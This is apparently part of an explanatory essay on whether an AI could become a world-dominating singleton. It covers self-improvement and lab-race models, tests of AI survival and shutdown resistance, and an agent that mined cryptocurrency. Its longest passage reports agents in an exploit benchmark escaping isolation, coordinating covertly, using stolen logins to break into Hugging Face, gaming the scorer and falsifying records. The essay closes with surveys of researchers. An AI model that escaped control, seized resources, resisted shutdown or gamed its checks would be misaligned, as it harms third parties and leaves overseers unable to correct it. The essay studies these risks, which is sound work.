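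If a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 per cent, the software improves by about 15 per cent. That adds roughly 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1 further point, so each one-point gain leads to another of about the same size.

To estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which engineers at Anthropic estimated that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was doubtful that they helped at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, one extra point would lead to only about 0.56 of another, and each further gain would be smaller than the last. Productivity would have to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold, where one extra point leads to a full further point.

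The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The result is also sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey. If efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, another estimate they list for small models, the threshold would be about 42 per cent. Their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet strong enough is reasonable, but the data could support quite different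 answers.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a superintelligence. AI might speed up the research that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster, until the remaining work limited further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AIs might also get much better at AI research without getting much better at persuasion, war or running a factory, and an AI trying to take over the world would need some of those skills.

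### Several laboratories at once

A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, looks at how improvements circulate between laboratories. For a single laboratory, he defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could speed up further research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones.

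In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3 and ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 when ability reaches 0.2, and falls to about 0.74 at 0.5 because progress has become harder. A laboratory could gain a lead while R is high and then slow down, giving its rivals time to catch up.

Laboratories can also speed one another up. Suppose two of them each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's work. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

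Burtsev compares closed laboratories, which share little, with an open group that shares a lot. The gaps between the closed laboratories gradually widen, and the first to reach superintelligence takes about 6.1 years to get there from general human-level AI. The open group takes about 2.8 years, even though Burtsev assumes it puts in less effort. He chose these numbers to show how the model works, not as forecasts. The comparison suggests that rapid progress and a single winner don't have to go together, since sharing can speed everyone up while secrecy lets one laboratory get ahead.

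### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy became large enough. In Forethought's simplest model, countries don't trade or copy one another, and the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

Trade changes this, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the others. Forethought thinks the United States could get there through AI, citing Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give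 the United States about 73 per cent of the total.

The leader would also have to do without foreign goods or bargain for them. No country can currently make advanced chips entirely by itself. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's economy then doubled every few weeks, it would recover within months, and the leader could get better terms by threatening to stop trading.

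Copying is a more serious obstacle. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but Germany would then have the robots. To keep its lead, the United States would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, as well as keep out spies and hackers. Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and isn't sure that any country would make one. It adds that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

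In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader replies that leaks would become much rarer once AIs replaced human staff, because no human engineer would know the secrets and be open to bribes. The reader thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and others didn't attack it or impose a very strict embargo. This assumes that the AIs stay loyal to the country and can defend its computers.

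Space offers another route to dominance, because almost all the Sun's energy misses the Earth. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. If the country could only take a share in proportion to its output, space would help it keep a dominant position but not gain one.

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible" that a company could. In all these cases, people would hold the advantage at first. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who want their country to win an AI race rarely use Bostrom's term "singleton". For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority". A country that gained such superiority by letting AIs run its economy and army would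 be safe from its rivals but completely dependent on those AIs' goals.

### Why a close race today may not stay close

Competing AI companies still learn a great deal from one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. Forethought thinks that even the graph in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build.

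A rival can also make up for a modest lead in software with more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A company six months behind in software would therefore need √3, or about 1.7, times as much computing power to match the leader. If the computing power needed fell by nine-tenths each year, the company would need about 3.2 times as much, and a rich competitor could obtain either amount.

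Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI's role in AI research is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for the models it released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and both companies have a commercial interest in showing that their models are useful.

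If AIs take over more of the research, some of the things that keep competitors at similar levels could weaken. Engineers take ideas with them when they change employers, which an AI doesn't do. KatjaGrace points out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is advancing at a similar speed. After that point, a company could advance without sharing much. A laboratory whose reproduction number had just passed 1 might still look ordinary for a while, because acceleration begins slowly in Burtsev's model.

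The current leader will not necessarily win. A rival could reach that point first, or they could all reach it within weeks of one another. Politics and shortages of chips and electricity could also slow everyone down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Many copies, or several AIs that agree

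A singleton could consist of a million copies of an AI, acting as one agent because they all wanted the same state of the world. If each copy wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist, none would care which copy made them. But if each wanted to own the most paperclips, they would be rivals, even though they ran the same program. Copies might also diverge as they learned different things.

AIs with different goals might cooperate to avoid a war. Suppose two of them control resources worth 100, a war would destroy half, and the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning what is left. On average, the stronger would get 30 from fighting and the weaker 20. If they agree to split everything 60 to 40, each gets twice as much. But either might break the agreement if it grew stronger. They might solve this by jointly building a new AI that served both goals in the agreed proportions, if each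 could check that the other hadn't tampered with it.

An AI with no hope of overpowering its rivals might still join them in overpowering everyone else. Bostrom's broad definition would count that alliance as a singleton if it produced coordinated action and nobody could challenge it. The alliance could form even if no project ever had a large lead.

Omohundro hoped that a society of many AIs would be safer. In a 2007 talk, which a reader of Katja Grace's guide transcribed, he proposed a constitution that both humans and AIs would follow. He said humans probably couldn't monitor machines that thought much faster than they did, but AIs could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law.

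This would protect humans only if the law protected them and powerful AIs had a reason to keep it that way. Suppose one AI would gain 10 by taking a farmer's field, but another AI would impose a loss of 15 as punishment. The farmer is safe unless the two AIs agree to take the field and split it, in which case each gains 5 and neither punishes the other. The farmer needs at least one powerful AI that cares about farmers or that loses something when farmers lose their land.

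Without an agreement, competition could be just as dangerous. If one AI left the farmer's field alone, a rival might take it and use the energy to grow stronger. A reader of the guide argues that even if no AI dominates at first, one could do so at any later time and then remain in control. Several AIs could give people more time and more possible allies than one would, but if all of them were indifferent to people, none would have a reason of its own to leave the field alone.

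## Tests and incidents: resource-seeking in current AI systems

Today's AI systems can show whether software with an ordinary task tries to acquire resources it wasn't given, though nobody has built a machine that could dominate the world. Developers now run language models as agents that write code, use other programs and work for days at a time. These agents have many chances to take resources they could use.

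### What would count as evidence

An experiment or incident supports the instrumental convergence thesis if an AI gains a resource that nobody asked it to gain, and does so because the resource helps with some other goal. A program that buys shares on its owner's instructions doesn't count. Nor does a chatbot that steals a ship while playing a pirate, because it is telling the story its user wanted. An agent that finds a bug in a video game and scores millions of points has exploited a flawed scoring system, but it hasn't acquired anything it could use elsewhere. If it broke into the game company's computers to look for the bug, the break-in would count, because access to those computers is a resource and the agent took it to score points.

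The hard part is showing that the AI took the resource because it was useful. For that, researchers need a comparison:

P(takes the resource | it helps with the goal) > P(takes the resource | it doesn't help)

Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks that need extra computing power and 100 that don't. If it takes extra computing power in 30 tasks from the first group and 2 from the second, it probably does so to complete the tasks. If it takes extra computing power in 30 tasks in each group, it more likely does so out of habit or by accident.

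Another kind of evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It can contain an explicit plan, but the stated reason can also have little to do with what the model did.

### Starving agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight language models as agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s model of simple agents competing for food. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Standing still used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could gain 50 units by stepping onto an energy source, give energy to other agents, or kill them and take theirs. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents these rules but no aim.

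In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent could at best double the time it had left by killing its neighbour. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version in which they told the agent, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) |
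|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when an extra sentence described it as a player in a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, but the extra sentence may instead have changed the story the model was continuing. In fiction, starving creatures often fight when they meet, while a player in a game has less at stake. One agent told its victim there were "no hard feelings", which sounds more like film dialogue than a calculation about energy.

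Each condition also seems to have had only six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. A gap as large as GPT-4o's, with five attacks in one condition and one in the other, would then turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence made no difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text gives the opposite result from its table. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

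Even with more trials, we couldn't learn much about instrumental goals from this experiment, because the agents had no other goal that the energy could serve. In a second experiment, Masumori and Ikegami gave them one, telling them to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When it led through poison that would soon kill the agents, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of the trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied.

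The agents that turned back gave up the treasure to stay alive, which differs from what Omohundro predicted. His chess robot protects itself so that it can go on playing chess. An agent that wanted only the treasure would cross the poison if crossing gave it some chance of success and turning back gave it none, so the agents that turned back weren't treating survival as a means to getting the treasure.

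Masumori and Ikegami think models pick up survival-minded habits from human writing, which is full of them. They leave open whether the models really form goals or only match patterns. If they are right, an AI could inherit from people a tendency to preserve itself and gather resources, whether or not doing so helped with its task. That would also be a problem, but it is different from the one Bostrom described and might be easier to train away.

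### Tests of shutdown

An AI that avoids shutdown can keep using the resources it has, so shutdown tests are also relevant to resource-seeking. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a well-known set of these tests by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. The models worked through a series of questions. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next question would run a script that switched them off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

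Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some systems may already resist in some situations, but adds that most of the results from twelve of the models could well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some future systems will resist shutdown from the claim that some will resist when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe. A model that skips a shutdown script to finish a quiz gives some support to the first claim and very little to the second.

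A test like this also places conflicting demands on the model, which has questions to answer while a script is about to shut it down. If nobody has said which takes priority, a model that gets round the script may just be carrying out its assigned task. Testers can check this by repeating the test with a plain statement that shutdown comes first. Unclear instructions were probably the cause if the model then stops resisting, but continued resistance is much more worrying.

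The behaviour would still be relevant if it came from uncertainty about instructions. Omohundro's robot also resists shutdown just to keep playing chess, and nobody had told it that being switched off mattered more than the game. The comparison would show how easily people could correct the behaviour in today's models.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the next case, the resource was computing power, and the engineers who discovered the behaviour weren't testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on ROME, a language model designed to carry out long programming tasks. A team using Alibaba's cloud servers trained it, partly by reinforcement learning.

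The cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations kept coming back, and when the engineers checked the times against their own records, they found that the suspicious traffic always occurred during episodes in which the agent was running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted the team's graphics processors from training to mining and opened an outside connection that could weaken the team's control. The agent had not been instructed to do any of this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

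This meets half of the standard, since the agent took computing capacity that nobody had given it for that purpose. It is much less clear whether it did so to serve another goal. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", but if mining didn't help with the task, it is hard to see what goal it served. The team doesn't report how often the agent mined, what its reasoning was, or where the coins would have gone. Their destination matters because an agent that wanted money would need some way to keep and spend it.

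The agent may have mined cryptocurrency for reasons other than resource-seeking. People who break into servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and published reports describe many of their methods, so the agent could have reproduced commands from its training data. It could also have stumbled on mining while trying things out. To distinguish these explanations from real resource-seeking, the team would have to check whether the agent mined more often when extra money or computing power would have helped it. The incident does show that training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, and that engineers may first learn of it from a firewall alert.

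### The attack on Hugging Face

A much better documented case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI later published a technical report on it. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

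The models were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is given a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep every agent isolated from the others and from the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

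Some of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no way of reaching the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents got past the controls on internet access, found login details that other people had left exposed, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and copied four private collections of code.

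OpenAI's figures provide the kind of comparison that the mining incident lacks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other task.

We would expect this if agents looked for outside help because they needed it. But the ratio probably exaggerates the effect, because agents with impossible tasks keep running after those with easy tasks have finished, which gives them more time to come across the message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

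### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR used AI tools to label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
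| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents broke into another company mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the named flaw. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting flags they already had.

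OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and describes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Hugging Face gives a similar account of the agents' aims. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. On all these accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for something they could use, not out of hostility, which is how Bostrom expects an indifferent AI to treat people.

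The attack therefore meets the standard better than the other cases. Cheating on a test only exploits a score, but in the attack the agents took resources, other people's login details and machines, to help with the test. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details match Bostrom's thesis most closely, because both are useful for many tasks. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined it hoping to find something worth sharing.

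These labels are not very reliable. METR didn't have time to check them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the records, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had presented some findings misleadingly. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records.

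Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the others, which simple self-interest doesn't easily explain. Many of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose, but they also had nothing to gain for their own scores. OpenAI thinks this habit of cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. Such a group is closer to one agent with many copies than to a crowd of rivals, even though each copy had its own task.

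The agents were not completely indifferent to what people wanted. One refused to join because it recognised the attack as malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, although it went on using stolen login details. A third blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security.

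These scruples rarely changed the agents' behaviour much. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one went on because its task was impossible and its peers were also taking part. A model can evidently recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway, so reassuring answers like those Thorstad got from GPT-4o are a poor guide to what an agent will do. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

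### Reasoning or habit

The agents may have worked out that more access would help them, or their training may have given them a habit of probing whatever they could reach. OpenAI found evidence of such a habit when it reviewed its training records.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent explored its surroundings and gave itself full administrative control of the machine just to change the timestamp. It was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann had warned that training could reward power-seeking in this way.

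A pure habit would show up about equally in easy and impossible tasks, so the large gap suggests that need contributed. But 44 of the 100 agents were exploring an opportunity, and many couldn't specify what they were looking for. Both explanations are probably partly true. In the timestamp example, they would be hard to separate even in principle, because the agent needed the access and training then rewarded the agent for getting it.

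If agents seek access out of habit, developers should be able to weaken the habit by repairing broken tasks and no longer rewarding agents for breaking out of them. But an agent that understands why access is useful could decide to seek it again whenever it had a difficult goal and no strong reason to hold back.

The software and instructions around the agents also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions it normally has in ChatGPT. This is encouraging, although OpenAI has an interest in reporting it. A company with many agents could still have many cases at the lower rate. If 20 per cent of agents compromised infrastructure without that setup and 0.2 per cent did with it, a company running 50,000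 agents would have 100 cases. In July, a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours.

### From a blocked task to a singleton

All these agents had limited tasks, and people could still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI shut down the research model after it discovered what had happened. The incident is good evidence that an AI will sometimes take resources to pursue a modest goal, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had already achieved its goal and nobody could stop it.

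The agents in the attack sought more resources because they were failing at their tasks. Bostrom's AI with 32 paperclips, by contrast, has almost certainly succeeded and takes more only to become slightly more certain. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so agents with solvable tasks had no opportunity to keep checking it. The fact that they rarely appeared on the message board therefore doesn't show that an AI stops looking for resources once it has what it needs.

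One agent faced a choice rather like that of the paperclip AI. It was more than 90 per cent confident that it had the right flag, but had also prepared a way of tampering with the scorer as insurance. It dropped the plan because it estimated that tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the chance of ruining its own submission might be above 20 per cent. It also expected a strict scorer to reject the result because the tampering didn't use the named flaw. A secure singleton would face far fewer risks of this kind, so even a small benefit might be enough for it to go ahead.

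The agents' interest in Hugging Face faded, partly because they found nothing there about the scorer. But a large share of them had also stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish. The rest returned to OpenAI's systems, and by 13 July they had administrator access to the internal software store they had been using as a message board. METR doesn't know what they did with that access. Its investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so we don't know how far they would have gone to get a passing score.

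These cases also don't show that most AIs would behave this way, which is what Thorstad asks for. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, which had been rewarded in training for similar behaviour. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, five of the eight models never attacked anyone. However, Thorstad expects more capable AIs to make fewer mistakes of this sort, and that now seems less likely, because the research model was highly capable and used that capability to break into more systems.

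A better test of Bostrom's claim would use an agent that had finished its task, could keep running, and could take more resources without any risk to itself. Researchers could then measure whether it kept taking more. The closest test so far is a longer run of the grid world, with up to 60 agents. Once agents running GPT-4.1 mini had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, they mostly stayed where they were. Agents running GPT-4o kept exploring even though they had enough energy. But exploring is different from hoarding energy, and Masumori and Ikegami had given neither model a goal that more energy would help it achieve.

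## Surveys: what AI researchers and forecasters think of the argument

Surveys can show how many AI experts accept or doubt each premise of Bostrom's argument, but not whether the argument is sound, since a majority could easily be wrong about a machine that nobody has built.

While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to AI researchers, including the 100 most cited people in the field. They warned in the invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered (reprinted in Bostrom and Müller, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). In the most recent large surveys, 10 to 15 per cent of the people contacted replied.

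### Russell's version of the argument

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

One set of questions presents Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that an AI's objective may not match human values, and that a capable enough system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to succeed at its task. It may also cause extreme changes in things its objective leaves out. An AI told only to maximise a region's wheat harvest, for example, might drain every river there. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". His argument is close to Bostrom's, but it doesn't require one AI to dominate the world.

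The survey's next questions are whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers from October 2023, when 15 per cent of those contacted took part. Forty-one per cent called the problem "very important", and another 13 per cent considered it among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven per cent thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on.

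Researchers used to think the problem was easier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 only 33 per cent called it harder than other problems, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on. The two waves questioned different groups, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

Saying that the problem is important is a much weaker claim than saying that a catastrophe is likely. Someone who expected only mild faults, such as an AI caring slightly too much about green tea (Thorstad's example), could still call the problem very important. Russell's argument also combines several claims, and a respondent might accept the one about badly chosen objectives but doubt the one about resources.

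### Which steps researchers doubt

In 2023, about 650 respondents also judged some of these claims separately, rating how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Eighty-two per cent thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

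This estimate is surprisingly low, because the question is about only some systems and doesn't require them to succeed. The agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store in July 2026 arguably had the trait already, 17 years early. A respondent who took "power" to mean political power could reasonably disagree.

Respondents also doubted that AI would pull far ahead of people very quickly. Asked about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. A slower rise would make a short lead less likely to be decisive. But the median respondent also gave about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct.

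None of these questions is about whether a single AI would dominate. A researcher could accept all of Russell's argument and still expect many AIs to keep one another in check.

### How wording changes the estimates

The best-known results are estimates of the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts gave each respondent to this part one of three wordings of the question.

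| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second wording is the closest to Bostrom's argument. It covers only some of the ways AI advances could cause disaster, leaving out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to start a plague. Its probability therefore can't be higher than that of the first, yet the median answer was twice as high. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large, so the more likely explanation is that describing a loss of control makes it easier to imagine.

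The 2024 wave gives higher figures. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. For the first wording, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent. This probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined the three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

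Researchers worry more about other risks than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. According to Portfolio, 46 per cent thought such an AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 83 per cent for the spread of false information. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results are compatible with the extinction estimates, because a person can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and still worry more about something that is already happening.

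Wording affects dates most. In 2024, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. *Thousands of AI Authors* also cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question gave examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but we shouldn't read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

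### The people who didn't answer

In the 2024 wave, about 760 people gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and about 730 gave a lower one. To conclude that about half of AI researchers would give at least 10 per cent, we have to assume that the people who didn't answer are similar to those who did. Depending on what those people think, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 4 to 96 per cent, though neither extreme is plausible.

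A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted that the respondents were representative, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Busy researchers who were worried might not have opened it either. In 2023, the organisers found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely. But within each group, worried people may still have been more likely to reply.

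The survey also probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals AI Impacts uses to find respondents. The 2024 respondents answered before the attack on Hugging Face, so we don't know how it affected their views.

### Whether sceptics know the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether people reject arguments about existential risk because they find them weak or because they have never heard them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied, and he surveyed 111 people in all, two-thirds of them academic researchers.

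Participants rated how well they knew several terms. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, which is misleading.

Many respondents accepted part of the idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. But 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35 per cent that we could always turn off AIs that behaved badly. These beliefs tended to go together, and Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

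People who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in concern. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29 per cent expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Only about 23 people knew the term that well, so the gap amounts to about three people.

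Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His results fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse, that people who are already worried read more about the subject. About ten of his participants were AI safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and were far more concerned than everyone else. If they averaged 2 points higher on his five-point familiarity scale, and scores in the whole sample had a standard deviation of 1.3, those ten people would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the others.

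Field also tested his suggestion more directly by randomly giving participants one of four short readings, including an excerpt in which Russell explains the danger and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the differences were too small to show that any of the readings had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and a few minutes with an excerpt is a weak test of what someone would think after studying the argument.

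### A debate between worried and unworried people

A much longer debate didn't change many minds either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants were specialists in relevant subjects, and the unworried ones were mainly superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Because the institute chose participants this way, the study has no response rate and can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

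The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the two groups questioned each other and looked for the source of their disagreement. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
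|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Unworried | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the other group's. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information didn't cause the disagreement, because if it had, so much exposure to opposing views would have changed people's minds more.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question, because the agents acquired resources but people could still stop them.

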